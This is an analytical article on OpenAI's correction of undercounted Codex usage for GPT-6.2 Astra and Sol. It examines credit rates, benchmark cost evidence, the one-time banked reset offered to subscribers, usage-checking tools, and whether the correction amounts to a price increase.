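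The distinction is less clear for anyone who buys credits, because the count determines when the free allowance ends. Suppose a weekly allowance were worth 1,000 credits, an invented figure, and a subscriber did Astra work worth 1,200. In launch week, OpenAI would have deducted about 857 credits, so the subscriber would not have needed to buy any. Under the corrected count, the same work would exceed the allowance by 200 credits. Those would cost $8 on top of the subscription, at the 4 cents per credit implied by OpenAI's Enterprise rates.

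If OpenAI also undercounted usage by enterprise customers whose contracts charge by the credit or dollar, their invoices for launch week would have been too low, which is a billing error in the strict sense. Sottiaux's phrase "most users" doesn't make clear whether these customers are included.

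## Whether GPT-6.2 still allows more work than the models before it

After the correction, Sottiaux maintained that an allowance still lasts longer on GPT-6.2 Astra than on GPT-6 Astra, and longer on GPT-6.2 Sol than on GPT-6.1 Sol. An allowance could last longer because OpenAI deducts less for each token, because the new models need fewer tokens for the same task, or both. Both reasons seem to apply to Astra. The rates for Sol have not changed, so the claim about Sol is true only if GPT-6.2 Sol needs fewer tokens than GPT-6.1 Sol for the same task.

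The undercounting does not distort most of the evidence, because the tests measure tokens used or their cost at API rates, which the error did not affect.

### Lower rates on Astra, unchanged rates on Sol

On OpenAI's credit rate card, GPT-6 Astra uses 250 credits per million tokens of fresh input, 25 per million of cached input and 1,250 per million of output. GPT-6.2 Astra's rates are 20% lower for fresh input and output, and 60% lower for cached input. The bug-fixing task that uses 90 credits on GPT-6.2 Astra would use 137.5 on GPT-6 Astra if both models used the same number of tokens of each type. Cached input accounts for 30 of the 47.5 credits saved.

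The saving therefore depends on how much of a task is cached input. A task with no cached input would use 20% fewer credits than before, and one that was almost all cached input would use nearly 60% fewer. Long agent sessions save the most because a large share of their usage is cached input.

GPT-6.1 Sol has the same rates as GPT-6.2 Sol, so the example task uses 22.5 credits on either. Only subscribers switching from the older GPT-6 Sol get a lower rate, because cached input uses twice as many credits on that model, where the same task would use 27.5 credits.

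The next table applies these rates to a hypothetical allowance of 1,000 credits. It assumes that every model needs the same tokens and that the allowance follows the credit rates. The launch-week rows use the average undercount.

| | Deducted per task | Tasks per allowance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 137.5 | 7.3 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, launch week | 64.3 | 15.6 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, corrected | 90 | 11.1 |
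| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.5 | 44.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, launch week | 18 | 55.6 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, corrected | 22.5 | 44.4 |

In this example, someone who moved from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra got more than twice as much work from the allowance in launch week, and still gets 53% more after the correction. That advantage would disappear if GPT-6.2 Astra used 53% more tokens per task in the same mix. Without cached input, the advantage would be 25%. GPT-6.2 Sol has no such advantage, so if it needs as many tokens as GPT-6.1 Sol, the correction eliminated the entire launch-week gain.

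### Average credits per message

OpenAI's older per-message charges for Enterprise give a rough check on real work. OpenAI says a message uses about 16 credits on average with GPT-6 Astra and 9 with GPT-6.2 Astra, or 44% less. With the token mix of the bug-fixing task, the lower rates alone would reduce 16 credits to about 10.5. The rest of the drop suggests that GPT-6.2 Astra also uses somewhat fewer tokens per message, although a larger share of cached input could have the same effect.

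The average for Sol is about 4 credits on both versions. Because these averages are rounded, the true ones could differ by a fifth in either direction. A modest gain on Sol is therefore possible, but the figures don't show one.

OpenAI doesn't explain how it calculated these averages. If it based them on launch-week use, and if the undercounting also affected credits, the correct averages would be about 12.6 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5 for GPT-6.2 Sol. Astra's average would still be well below its predecessor's, but Sol's would be above its predecessor's.

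### What OpenAI reported at launch

In OpenAI's launch figures, GPT-6.2 Astra used 22% fewer output tokens than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2 and scored 6.2 percentage points higher (郑, 2026, *深拆 GPT-6.2 Astra*). GDPval v2 is an OpenAI test of complex work in fields such as consulting, finance and biotechnology.

In the bug-fixing task, output accounts for 30 of the 90 credits, so a 22% cut in output would bring the total to 83.4 credits, a further saving of only about 7%, unless the model also read less. Together with the lower rates, that would give a subscriber about 65% more tasks than on GPT-6 Astra.

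OpenAI also compared costs at API prices on two other tests, according to Newsroom America. GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, and by 9 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work. It cost less than a third as much on each. Lower prices can't explain the whole saving, because they would only bring the cost down to 40% even if every token were cached input. GPT-6.2 Astra must also have used fewer tokens or a cheaper mix of them. If the mix was the same as in the bug-fixing task, it used about half as many tokens as GPT-6 Astra, or fewer.

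Results like these may depend on effort settings, since a new model at moderate effort can sometimes beat an older one at maximum effort for much less money. A subscriber who keeps the same setting after switching models may save less.

The launch post also quoted Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. In Harvey's evaluations, GPT-6.2 Astra completed more than three times as many legal tasks as GPT-6 Astra, with 34.5% fewer output tokens. If the token figure covers all attempts, output per completed task fell by at least 78%. Much of that drop comes from the higher completion rate, so it is weak evidence of a similar drop on tasks that GPT-6 Astra could already finish.

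The launch figures are less useful for Sol. OpenAI said GPT-6.2 Sol is more efficient than GPT-6.1 Sol, but the figures in Newsroom America's report compare it with Astra models. On the LifeVal test, for example, GPT-6.2 Sol outscored GPT-6 Astra at about a seventh of the cost. Price alone could explain the lower cost, because Sol's rates are a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's for fresh input and output and a tenth for cached input.

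### Independent measurements

Tests that measure cost in dollars can also show credit use, because API prices are proportional to credit rates. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* lists API prices of $10, $1 and $50 per million tokens for GPT-6 Astra, and $2, $0.10 and $10 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Each price is exactly 4 cents per credit.

The best independent evidence on Sol comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs AI models through a standard set of tests and records the cost per task. Its *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (September 2026) gave an average cost per task of $0.72 for GPT-6.1 Sol at maximum effort and $3.26 for GPT-6 Astra. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. If GPT-6 Astra's cost didn't change between the two reports, GPT-6.2 Sol cost about $0.49 per task, roughly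 a third less than GPT-6.1 Sol.

Since the token prices are identical, a saving of that size would have to come from using fewer tokens or a cheaper mix of them. The same allowance would then cover nearly 50% more work. But the September figures come from an earlier version of the index, and a change in the tests could raise or lower the ratio, so it is less certain how large the saving is than that there is one.

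Anyone satisfied with GPT-6 Astra could switch to GPT-6.2 Sol and, on these tests, get about the same quality for a sixth or a seventh of the credits. GPT-6.1 Sol had already offered most of that saving.

micjm's *OpenAI may be in cost control mode* (2026) compares token counts on developers' own work. The data come from Agent Duel, a system micjm is building in which two models attempt the same task and users vote on the results. For each of 18 models with more than 100 eligible votes, micjm compared the median number of output tokens with that of its opponents on the same completed tasks. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol were close to their opponents in how much they reasoned. Both GPT-6.2 models reasoned far less.

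The drop in output tokens had a p-value of 0.022 for Astra and 0.0055 for Sol, and the drop in reasoning tokens had p-values of 0.0064 and 0.00013. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed by chance if nothing had changed. The drops are unlikely to be flukes, and the evidence is stronger for Sol, where it matters more. But p-values don't measure the size of a drop, and the comparison could shift if the GPT-6.2 models faced opponents that reason more. The comparison also leaves out tasks that a model never completed, where an unproductive loop would waste the most tokens.

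Willison's drawing test suggests that the saving may depend on the effort setting. These are the API costs of one drawing, in US cents:

| Effort | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 18.37 | 11.55 | 3.66 | 2.41 |
| Extra high | 33.85 | 17.70 | 5.39 | 6.74 |
| Max | 63.21 | 88.71 | 13.48 | 13.69 |

GPT-6.2 Astra cost 37% less than the old Astra at high effort and 48% less at extra high, but 40% more at max. The prompt is short, so nearly all of the cost is for output, and the price per output token fell 20%. GPT-6.2 Astra therefore produced about 21% fewer tokens at high effort and 35% fewer at extra high, but about 75% more at max. GPT-6.2 Sol cost 34% less than the old Sol at high effort, 25% more at extra high and about the same at max.

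Each model made only one drawing at each setting, so chance could explain any of these differences. Artificial Analysis ran many more tasks and found a saving on Sol even at the top settings, so its result deserves more weight. Still, subscribers who use Astra at max, or the Ultra setting built on it, have the least reason to assume that the new version will let them do more work with the same allowance.

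### Fewer tokens and unfinished work

A model that stops early also uses fewer tokens. Keverenge reported complaints from early testers that included the models stopping some jobs too soon, and micjm describes both models as outliers for "underthinking". Repeat attempts could cancel out the saving. If GPT-6.2 Sol needed 20% fewer credits per attempt than GPT-6.1 Sol, the saving would be gone once one task in four needed a full second attempt that GPT-6.1 Sol would not have needed.

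Test results are mixed on whether this happens. On Artificial Analysis' general index, GPT-6.2 Astra gained 5 points over GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol gained 2 over GPT-6.1 Sol, so on most kinds of work the models did not get cheaper by doing worse. But on Artificial Analysis' coding index, which ran the models in Codex at maximum effort, Astra stayed level and Sol lost 3 points. Most of Sol's loss came from one test on which it was more likely than GPT-6.1 Sol to leave key facts out of its answers. Several effort levels of both GPT-6.2 models were still among the best value for coding, meaning that no other model scored higher for less money.

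Astra's savings come with equal or better results in every broad test here, but some of Sol's savings in Codex may come from less complete answers.

### Message estimates for Plus

The only published figures that measure the allowance directly are OpenAI's estimates of how many messages Plus users can send in a five-hour period. The estimates for the older models come from OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI has since listed ranges for GPT-6.2.

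| | Older model | GPT-6.2 | GPT-6.2 if based on undercounted use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | 5–45 | 6–50 | 4.3–36 |
| Sol | 15–160 | 17–180 | 14–144 |

The unadjusted ranges support Sottiaux's claim. The new Astra allows 11% to 20% more messages than the old one, and the new Sol about 13% more. But OpenAI has not said whether the GPT-6.2 figures reflect the corrected count. They need no adjustment if OpenAI calculated them from the rates it meant to apply, and they are too high if it took them from launch-week use. The last column corrects for the second case by dividing the Astra figures by 1.4 and the Sol figures by 1.25. In that case, both models would allow fewer messages than their predecessors, and Sottiaux's claim would be wrong by this measure.

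For Astra, that reading is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. If the allowance follows the credit rates, GPT-6.2 Astra would have to use at least 46% more tokens per message than GPT-6 Astra for the number of messages to fall that far. The GDPval result, the Agent Duel data and the average credits per message are all evidence against such an increase.

Even the unadjusted Astra estimate is lower than expected from the credit rates. With the same tokens per message, the lower rates alone should allow at least 25% more messages, and considerably more in long sessions. Rounding may explain part of the gap, especially at the lower end, where the estimate rose from 5 to 6. People may also give the new model bigger jobs, or OpenAI may deduct more allowance for Astra than its credit rates would require. In that last case, subscribers would get less of the Astra price cut than customers who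 pay by the credit.

For the adjusted estimate to hold for Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol would have to use only about 10% more tokens per message than GPT-6.1 Sol. The Agent Duel data and the Artificial Analysis costs suggest a decrease, but a modest change in the work people give the model could produce a difference of that size. Sottiaux's claim is therefore less secure for Sol than for Astra.

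## The free reset given to subscribers

To make up for the correction, OpenAI gave subscribers one banked reset, a free refill of their allowance that they can save and use when they choose. Loupia, The News International and Faisal all report that the offer covered the Go, Plus, Pro and Business plans. The text Gupta quoted from OpenAI's 25 November email contained no mention of a reset, so subscribers probably first heard of the offer from Sottiaux's post about a day later.

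### Who received it

Faisal wrote in the article's summary that "every paid account gets a one-time reset", but the text below it names only the four plans. OpenAI therefore left out Enterprise and Edu customers, who also pay and had the new models, but included Go subscribers, who may not have had them. OpenAI may have left out Enterprise partly because Enterprise workspaces set their own monthly limits, so there is no standard allowance to refill.

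Some subscribers on the four plans may not have received the reset either. OpenAI's *How resets work in Codex* warns that being on the same plan as someone who received a reset does not guarantee one. A reply in *ChatGPT Business account did not receive the Codex 8M-user hard reset*, a thread on OpenAI's forum about an earlier offer, says OpenAI decides eligibility separately for each member of a Business account. Depending on the offer, a member may need recent activity in Work or Codex and a seat that OpenAI does not bill by usage. Some offers also exclude discounted or newly activated subscriptions. Press reports of the November offer mention no such conditions.

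Subscribers who can't find their free reset have little recourse, because OpenAI's support staff do not check eligibility or replace missing resets. When OpenAI introduced banked resets in June 2026, several Plus and Pro subscribers complained in *Flexible Rate Limit Resets for Codex* that the free reset promised to their plan had never appeared.

The offer of Fast mode at the standard rate for Business subscribers until 31 December is probably a separate promotion, not part of the compensation. Sottiaux mentioned it in the same announcement as the correction, but OpenAI describes it in its usage guide as a separate offer and does not link it to the error. Business subscribers who never used GPT-6.2 also benefit just as much.

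### How resets work

OpenAI has three types of reset. None of them permanently raises a plan's limits or adds credits.

| Type | Cost | When it refills the allowance | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banked | Free | When the subscriber uses it, before it expires | Accounts OpenAI selects for an offer |
| Automatic, or "global" | Free | As soon as OpenAI applies it | Accounts OpenAI selects for an offer |
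| Purchased | Paid | As soon as the payment goes through | Some Plus and Pro subscribers |

A full banked reset restores the monthly allowance on Go, the weekly allowance on the three Pro plans, and both the five-hour and weekly allowances on Plus and Business Standard. It does not reset separate limits, such as those on image generation and file uploads.

A subscriber can use a banked reset from the settings page only if less than 80% remains in at least one of the allowances it covers. Otherwise the reset stays in the account. Subscribers can also ask Codex to use a reset, but only once the five-hour or weekly allowance is down to 10% or less. They must use the reset by its expiry date, which OpenAI sets for each offer and shows in the account. The refilled allowance then runs for its normal period.

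On plans with two limits, the 80% rule allows subscribers to waste much of the reset. Suppose a Plus subscriber has used up the five-hour allowance but still has 90% of the weekly one. The five-hour allowance meets the condition, so the subscriber can use the reset, which restores both. The reset saves a wait of a few hours but adds only 10 percentage points to the weekly allowance.

A reset also restarts the period of each allowance it refills. In OpenAI's example, a reset on Tuesday restarts a weekly period that was due to end on Friday, so the next refresh comes the following Tuesday instead of that Friday. The subscription's billing date does not change.

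### What the reset is worth

Because of the restart, a reset is usually worth less than a full weekly allowance. Suppose the subscriber in OpenAI's example had nothing left on Tuesday. The reset provides a full allowance at once but delays every later refresh by four days. Someone who always uses up the allowance loses, on average, four sevenths of a weekly allowance to that delay. The net gain is three sevenths, the number of days left before the scheduled refresh divided by seven.

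The next table applies this to a subscriber whose corrected allowance covers 100 equal tasks a week. In launch week, the same allowance would have covered 140 tasks on Astra or 125 on Sol, a difference of 40 or 25 tasks.

| Days left when the allowance runs out | Tasks gained | Weeks of the Astra difference | Weeks of the Sol difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 86 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 71 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
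| 3 | 43 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 29 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 14 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Only a very heavy user, who used up a week's allowance in two days, would have five days left. Someone who worked steadily on Astra and just stayed within the limit in launch week would now run out after five days, with two left. For that person, the reset makes up for less than one week of the difference. The News International reports that some users called a single reset a thin apology. For steady Astra users, it is small compared with the change in how long their allowance lasts, but they also kept the extra work they did in launch week.

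Faisal advises saving the reset for a day when the allowance is nearly empty. That is sensible, but the date also matters, because resetting an empty allowance on the last day of the period gains only 14 tasks. The best time to use the reset is in a week when the allowance runs out early, if the reset hasn't expired by then.

The reset replaces any remaining allowance, so the subscriber loses whatever they would still have used. A heavy user therefore gains only if the share of the allowance remaining is smaller than the share of the week remaining. With 30% of the allowance and five days left, the user gains about 41 tasks (71 minus 30). With 80% of the allowance left instead, the user would lose about 9 tasks, but the settings page would not allow the reset.

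Light users may gain nothing from the reset. Someone who never uses more than a fifth of any allowance can't use it at all. Someone who uses half of the weekly allowance wouldn't need it refilled, though on Plus or Business Standard they might still use the reset to skip a five-hour wait.

Go subscribers could gain more relative to their plan because their allowance is monthly. If the same reasoning applies to a monthly period, a Go subscriber who runs out after ten days would gain about two thirds of a month's allowance.

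An automatic reset can also wipe out most of the benefit of using a banked one. OpenAI gives the example of a subscriber who uses a banked reset at 10 a.m., then uses 5% of the refilled allowance before an automatic reset arrives at 10:30. The automatic reset adds only those 5 percentage points, and OpenAI does not return the banked one. *Codex Resets*, a site that logs Sottiaux's announcements, had counted 35 resets by July 2026, 8.9 days apart on average. Many came without warning, so subscribers could rarely plan around them.

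### Complaints that free resets cost usage

Banked resets grew out of complaints about automatic ones. In *Questions about an unexpected Codex usage reset and new quota period* (jiaobinshi, 2026), a Pro subscriber reported having about 70% of the weekly allowance left on 3 June 2026 and expecting a refresh on 7 June. The next day, the allowance was back at 100%, but the refresh date had moved to 11 June. A reply signed Mark G. confirmed that the new allowance had replaced the old period and any balance left in it. The reset added 30% of a weekly allowance, but the four-day delay took away about 57%. The net loss was about 27%, assuming the subscriber would have used the remaining 70% before 7 June.

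About a week later, OpenAI began offering resets that subscribers could save for later. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *You can now beat ChatGPT Codex rate limits, if you have friends* that Go, Plus, Pro and Business users would each get one free, and that Plus and Pro users could earn up to three more by referring friends. But the automatic resets and the complaints continued.

In July, a subscriber started the forum thread *The “Free” Non-Banked Codex Reset May Have Reduced My Total Usage* after a reset refilled their weekly allowance while 77% of it was left and moved the next refresh from 19 to 21 July. On average, a heavy user would lose only about 6% of a weekly allowance from this change. But this subscription ended on 10 August, and the delay moved its last refresh from 9 to 11 August, so the subscriber would lose an entire refresh, although they would have had only about a day to use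 it.

Another subscriber in the thread, who paid €230 a month for Pro, had their remaining allowance go from 98% to 100% and their next refresh delayed by two days. They put the cost at €46 a month, assuming they would lose one weekly allowance in five. That could happen in a month when a refresh falls just after the subscription ends, but €46 is too high as an average. A week of the plan costs about €53, and the reset took away about 27% of a weekly allowance, or roughly €14.

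A third complaint came from a subscriber who had chosen to use several resets. Each one postponed the next refresh, and the subscriber began a new paid month with no Codex allowance left. They may not have lost any usage overall, since the resets had provided extra usage earlier. They objected that OpenAI had not made the postponement clear, and wrote that they would otherwise not have used the resets. The November reset also postpones the next refresh for anyone who uses it.

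OpenAI's staff replied in the thread that they had deployed a fix, and suggested clearing the browser's cookies and cache. The Pro subscriber did so and then reported another reset with another two-day delay. Staff later repeated that they had deployed a fix, and asked anyone whose refresh date was still changing to contact the support team. It is unclear what the fix was meant to change, because OpenAI now describes a new refresh date as a normal effect of all three types of reset. OpenAI also rules out credits or refunds for free resets that a subscriber loses or uses by accident.

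In the essay *About Tibo's Resets* (Tibo is Sottiaux's nickname), zrainbow writes that by August a few dissenters had joined the users who had jokingly called for resets.

### The price of a purchased reset

In August 2026, a Plus subscriber who had used up the weekly allowance saw a button offering a reset for $8, according to King of Computer Media's *Almost out of weekly quota?* (2026). Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is testing a pay-to-reset limits feature* describes a Reddit screenshot showing the same price. An OpenAI spokesperson said at the time that the company was exploring ways for some users to buy more usage after reaching their limits.

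OpenAI has since started selling resets to eligible Plus and Pro subscribers. OpenAI's *Paid weekly Work and Codex rate limit resets* gives no price, and subscribers see it only at checkout. The $8 is therefore a test price for Plus, and Pro subscribers may pay a different amount. A purchased reset restores the five-hour and weekly allowances immediately, and the new weekly period begins with the subscriber's next request in Work or Codex. Buyers can't save a purchased reset for later, so a free banked reset is slightly more flexible.

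If a reset still costs $8, the November reset saved $8 for a Plus subscriber who would otherwise have bought one. But Plus costs $20 a month, or about $4.60 a week, so a reset with five days left in the week provides only about $3.30 worth of the plan.

It is worth far more at API prices. FinOps LLM's *How much Codex does ChatGPT Pro include?* (2026) priced the requests in 27 weekly periods and found that a full Plus week had covered a median of $67 of use since August. Five sevenths of that is about $48, and even one seventh is almost $10. The estimate dates from September, before GPT-6.2, and few Plus subscribers would pay API prices for everything they do within their allowance.

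## What subscribers can check for themselves

OpenAI's tools show subscribers clearly how much allowance remains and give a fair idea of how much a particular task used. They do not let people on personal plans check whether OpenAI deducted usage at the right rate, which it failed to do in launch week.

### The usage page and the desktop app

Subscribers can see their remaining allowance, reset times and any credit balance in ChatGPT under Settings > Usage. The Codex desktop app has more detail, which is under Settings > Usage & billing > Analytics, according to OpenAI's guide to Work and Codex.

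| Tool | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Usage page | Remaining allowance, reset times, credit balance | How much each task used |
| Usage history, by model | Models used, across the allowance and credits | The rate OpenAI applied to the allowance |
| Credits history | Credits used over time, by product | The size of the allowance |
| Top chats | Credits used by each recent chat, with its models, reasoning effort and speed when available | Chats on other devices |

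Top chats is the most itemised record available to subscribers. It shows the total credits each chat has used, including work by subagents. These totals cover a chat's whole lifetime, whatever dates the subscriber selects for the charts, so a chat that began on 20 November and continued on 27 November has a single total for work before and after the correction. Starting a new chat for each task avoids this problem. The guide gives no way to convert a chat's credits into a percentage of the allowance, so a subscriber who wants that percentage has to check the usage page before and after the task, with nothing else running.

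The speed and effort labels are useful even without a percentage, because they can reveal an expensive setting that someone chose by mistake.

### What Enterprise users can check

Some Enterprise customers can check the rate, at least for credits. OpenAI's *Reviewing Work and Codex usage and using Personal Analytics in ChatGPT Desktop* describes a token history, available to eligible workspaces, that separates fresh input, cached input and output. A user can multiply those counts by the published credit rates and compare the result with the credit history for the same period.

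For example, if a subscriber's only task one day was the bug fix described earlier, run on GPT-6.2 Astra at standard speed, the credit history should show 90 credits. About 64 credits for the same task during launch week would suggest that OpenAI had undercounted credits as well as allowances. The comparison works best for days when the subscriber used one model at one speed, because rates differ by model and speed.

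The charts go back 30 days, so they still cover launch week in early December but won't by about Christmas. OpenAI could have revised the older figures since they first appeared. Users may need an administrator to turn on the credit display, and the view leaves out regular Chat use.

Totals for individual chats are less suitable for this check. For Enterprise, OpenAI describes them as estimates for the main conversation that may omit subagents, image generation and background activity. Its guide for personal plans says the totals include subagents. Anyone comparing figures with a colleague on a different type of plan could easily mistake this difference for a counting error.

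### The complaint that the count is opaque

Subscribers were asking for clearer usage information before GPT-6.2. In the forum thread *Why does the same workflow now consume my weekly usage in one day?*, one subscriber accepted that newer models might use more, but wanted to know before starting a task how much more it would use. Another saw their remaining weekly allowance drop suddenly from 12% or 13% to zero.

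After the November correction, Stegmüller at Hardwareluxx and Gupta at Industry Contents both criticised OpenAI for being opaque. Gupta's main practical concern was that a company paying for many seats cannot budget its agents' work if it doesn't know the size of either the allowance or the correction. Sottiaux has since published the size of the correction but not of the allowance.

OpenAI says its support staff cannot investigate why someone on a personal plan reached a limit early or used more credits than expected. They do help when purchased credits are missing or a paid reset fails to refill the allowance. People in managed workspaces can contact support if their usage seems wrong.

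OpenAI answers the complaint partly with the tools above and partly with its own monitoring. In the same guide, it says it "checks for errors in how Work and Codex count usage and deduct credits." There is some evidence that it does. OpenAI once announced on its status page that it had found an issue that made Codex usage run down too fast, and later marked it as resolved. It has therefore acknowledged errors against subscribers as well as errors in their favor.

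OpenAI also keeps an audit trail for purchased credits. The system records the amount and cause of each change to a credit balance, and saves that record together with the new balance so that the two always match. This protects well against losing or double-spending credits, but not against charging credits at the wrong rate.

The critics are right about the rate but somewhat less right about planning, because the credit rates are a fair guide to which models and settings use the most. Despite OpenAI's own checks, most users had a wrong count for about eight days.

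### Two Astra sessions in late November

A user called Dialogue reported on OpenAI's forum that their weekly balance fell by about 10 percentage points during a session with GPT-6.2 Astra on 25 November, and by nearly 20 during another on 26 November.

The rise from 10 to 20 points is too large for the correction alone to explain. If the correction had come between two sessions with the same work, 10 points should have become 14. To reach 20, the second session would also have had to involve about 43% more work.

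The dates don't fit well either, because OpenAI had fixed the count by early on 25 November and so probably counted both sessions at the corrected rate. In that case the difference came from something else, such as a longer task, higher effort or more subagents. If Dialogue was one of the Pro subscribers testing the shared allowance, Chat use could have lowered the balance too. Subscribers can't tell from the two percentages alone which of these causes applied.

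### A coding job that cost $270

Migdal's *OpenAI Codex pricing* describes a single job in much more detail. In August 2026 the company Quesma bought a $25 Business seat and allowed up to $270 of paid use beyond the included allowance. Migdal then had Codex change how a command-line program gets access to cloud storage. The job ran from one evening to the following afternoon, with up to seven subagents at a time, and used up both the seat's weekly allowance and the whole $270.

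Migdal priced the job's tokens at OpenAI's list rates and arrived at $283.44:

| | Cost at list rates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Subagents | $129.56 | 46% |
| Main agent, cached input | $117.36 | 41% |
| Main agent, output and fresh input | $36.52 | 13% |

A subscriber could not have guessed the cost from the length of the conversation. At the end of the job, the conversation contained about 128,000 tokens, which would cost $0.64 to read once. The actual cost was more than 400 times as high, mostly because the main agent reread the conversation at every step and subagents did much of the work. Migdal had also accidentally turned on Fast mode, which doubled the rates for about half the job and added $110.

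The bill is within 5% of the total calculated from token prices, so list prices seem a good guide to the cost of paid use. The match is slightly weaker evidence than it looks, because the bill could not have exceeded the $270 limit Quesma had agreed to.

The job is much less useful for measuring the included allowance. The allowance may have covered the remaining $13.44. But FinOps LLM put a full week of Plus at about $67, and OpenAI gives the same five-hour message estimates for Plus and Business Standard, so the seat had probably used most of its weekly allowance before the job began. Without knowing what percentage was left at the start, nobody can work out what a full week was worth.

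Migdal adds that colleagues finish a similar job every workday on the $200 Pro plan. Five such jobs a week would cost about $1,400 at list prices, or about $870 without the Fast mode premium. Migdal also cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of up to $14,000 a month for the same plan, or about $3,200 a week, and notes that five free resets may have raised that estimate. Subscribers can't detect a 40% change in the count from a range as wide as $870 to $3,200. These figures also predate GPT-6.2, and OpenAI has since raised the allowance for some Pro 200 subscribers.

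### Working back from Codex's own logs

Codex keeps log files on the subscriber's computer, and these contain token counts and the percentage of the allowance used. The forum post *Codex Pro x5 weekly capacity appears to have dropped ~30–33% in August* describes how a subscriber to the $100 Pro plan used these logs in August 2026 to measure the weekly allowance. The subscriber converted fresh input, cached input and output tokens into a common unit at the published credit rates, then added up the usage before OpenAI reported that the weekly allowance was used up.

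| Period in 2026 | Work covered by the full allowance, in credit equivalents |
|---|---|
| 11–16 June | 14,381 |
| 30 June – 5 July | about 15,024, estimated from 99% |
| 12–14 July | 14,202 |
| 13–17 August | 13,514 |
| 20–22 August | 9,613 |

The last period covered 29% less work than the one before it and 33% less than the median of the earlier ones. The subscriber did not claim that OpenAI had cut the allowance, and listed other possible causes, including a change in how much each model uses and activity missing from the local files.

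The subscriber's change of models is a particularly plausible cause. In mid-July the subscriber used almost only GPT-5.6 Sol, but in the last period 87% of the tokens went to the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra. The conversion corrects for this only if OpenAI deducts allowance in the same proportions as credits. If the allowance stayed at 14,381 and Sol counted as before, OpenAI must have deducted about 1.7 times as much for Terra as the credit rates imply. The logs are equally consistent with a smaller allowance.

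Subscribers still need to convert tokens to credits. In *ChatGPT Pro usage limits have dropped significantly*, another subscriber had used 195.5 million tokens and 28% of their weekly allowance, and estimated the full allowance at about 700 million tokens. That estimate applies only to the same model and the same mix of tokens. On GPT-6.2 Sol, 700 million tokens would use 1,750 credits as cached input and 175,000 as output.

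### A test that would measure the rate

A controlled test would combine these log records with repeated runs of one task. The subscriber would start each run in a new chat, with the same copy of the files and the same model, effort and speed. They would turn off scheduled jobs, code review and subagents, and avoid using the account on other devices or using Chat if it shares the allowance. They would note the percentage before and after each batch of runs, allow time for it to update, and use no resets in between.

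The same instructions can produce different token counts because an agent may take different steps each time, so the subscriber needs the counts from every run. Long breaks between requests can also increase usage. In Migdal's job, the cache expired during breaks of 3.1 and 12.6 hours, and the next request after each break was charged at the full input rate. On GPT-6.2 Astra, rereading 100,000 tokens uses 1 credit if they are still in the cache and 20 if they are not.

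With the token counts in millions, the subscriber could then fit this equation:

Percentage points used = (a × fresh input) + (b × cached input) + (c × output)

The unknowns a, b and c are the rates at which OpenAI deducts allowance. A subscriber needs at least three tasks with different mixes to find all three, such as reading a long file, asking repeated questions about it and writing a long document. If the allowance follows the credit rates for GPT-6.2 Astra, a, b and c should be in the ratio 20:1:100.

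One run of each task would rarely be enough. Suppose the usage page rounds to whole percentages and the weekly allowance is worth 3,000 credits, one of the invented sizes used earlier. The bug-fixing task would use 3 percentage points at the corrected rate and about 2.1 at the launch-week rate, and the page could show a change of 3 in either case. Ten runs would use 30 points or about 21, which are easy to tell apart. On plans with a five-hour limit, the percentage for that limit changes faster, so fewer runs are needed.

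Subscribers can no longer run this test at launch-week rates, because OpenAI applies the rates on its own servers. A test today measures only the corrected count, and it cannot show whether that count is the one OpenAI intended, because OpenAI has not published the size of the allowance. It could still provide a baseline for detecting later changes. Subscribers who can still select GPT-6 Astra could also run the same tasks on both versions to see whether GPT-6.2 Astra, which has lower credit rates, also uses less of the allowance.

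Old Codex logs are probably the best remaining evidence for launch week. The August post used records going back about ten weeks, so someone who mainly used GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex on their own computer may still have usable records from before and after the correction. If the average applied to them, each percentage point should cover about 29% less work after the fix. The four periods before the drop in the August figures differed by at most about 10%, so a 29% fall should be visible. The 20% fall expected on Sol would be harder to confirm from one subscriber's files, especially as OpenAI's error did not affect every request.

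## Whether the correction amounts to a price increase

Subscription prices did not change, but subscribers effectively pay 40% more per task on Astra than they did in launch week. Whether this amounts to a price increase depends mostly on whether launch week is a fair comparison.

### The effective price of a task

A task's effective price is the subscription price for a period multiplied by the share of that period's allowance the task uses.

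Pro 100 costs about $23 a week, so an Astra or Sol task that used 5% of the weekly allowance in launch week had an effective price of $1.15. After the correction, the Astra task uses 7% of the allowance, or $1.61, and the Sol task uses 6.25%, or $1.44.

These figures apply to subscribers who use up their allowance. The blogger minimaxir (2026) makes the same assumption in valuing a weekly reset on the $100 plan at $25. Someone who does ten tasks a week on that plan without using up the allowance pays $2.30 per task, before and after the correction. But a subscriber who now reaches the limit and buys credits to finish the week's work spends more, even though the subscription costs the same.

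### The argument for calling it a price increase

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Subscribers pay for the work they can do with a plan.
2. The same work now uses more of the allowance than it did in launch week.
3. Launch week is the right point of comparison.
4. Therefore, the price went up.

OpenAI has encouraged customers to judge price by the work done. When it launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that "pricing tokens doesn't make any sense" and that buyers should look at the price per completed task, according to CloudZero (2026). Brockman was defending a high price per token, but OpenAI made a similar pitch to subscribers in November, when it said GPT-6.2 would let them get more done within their limits.

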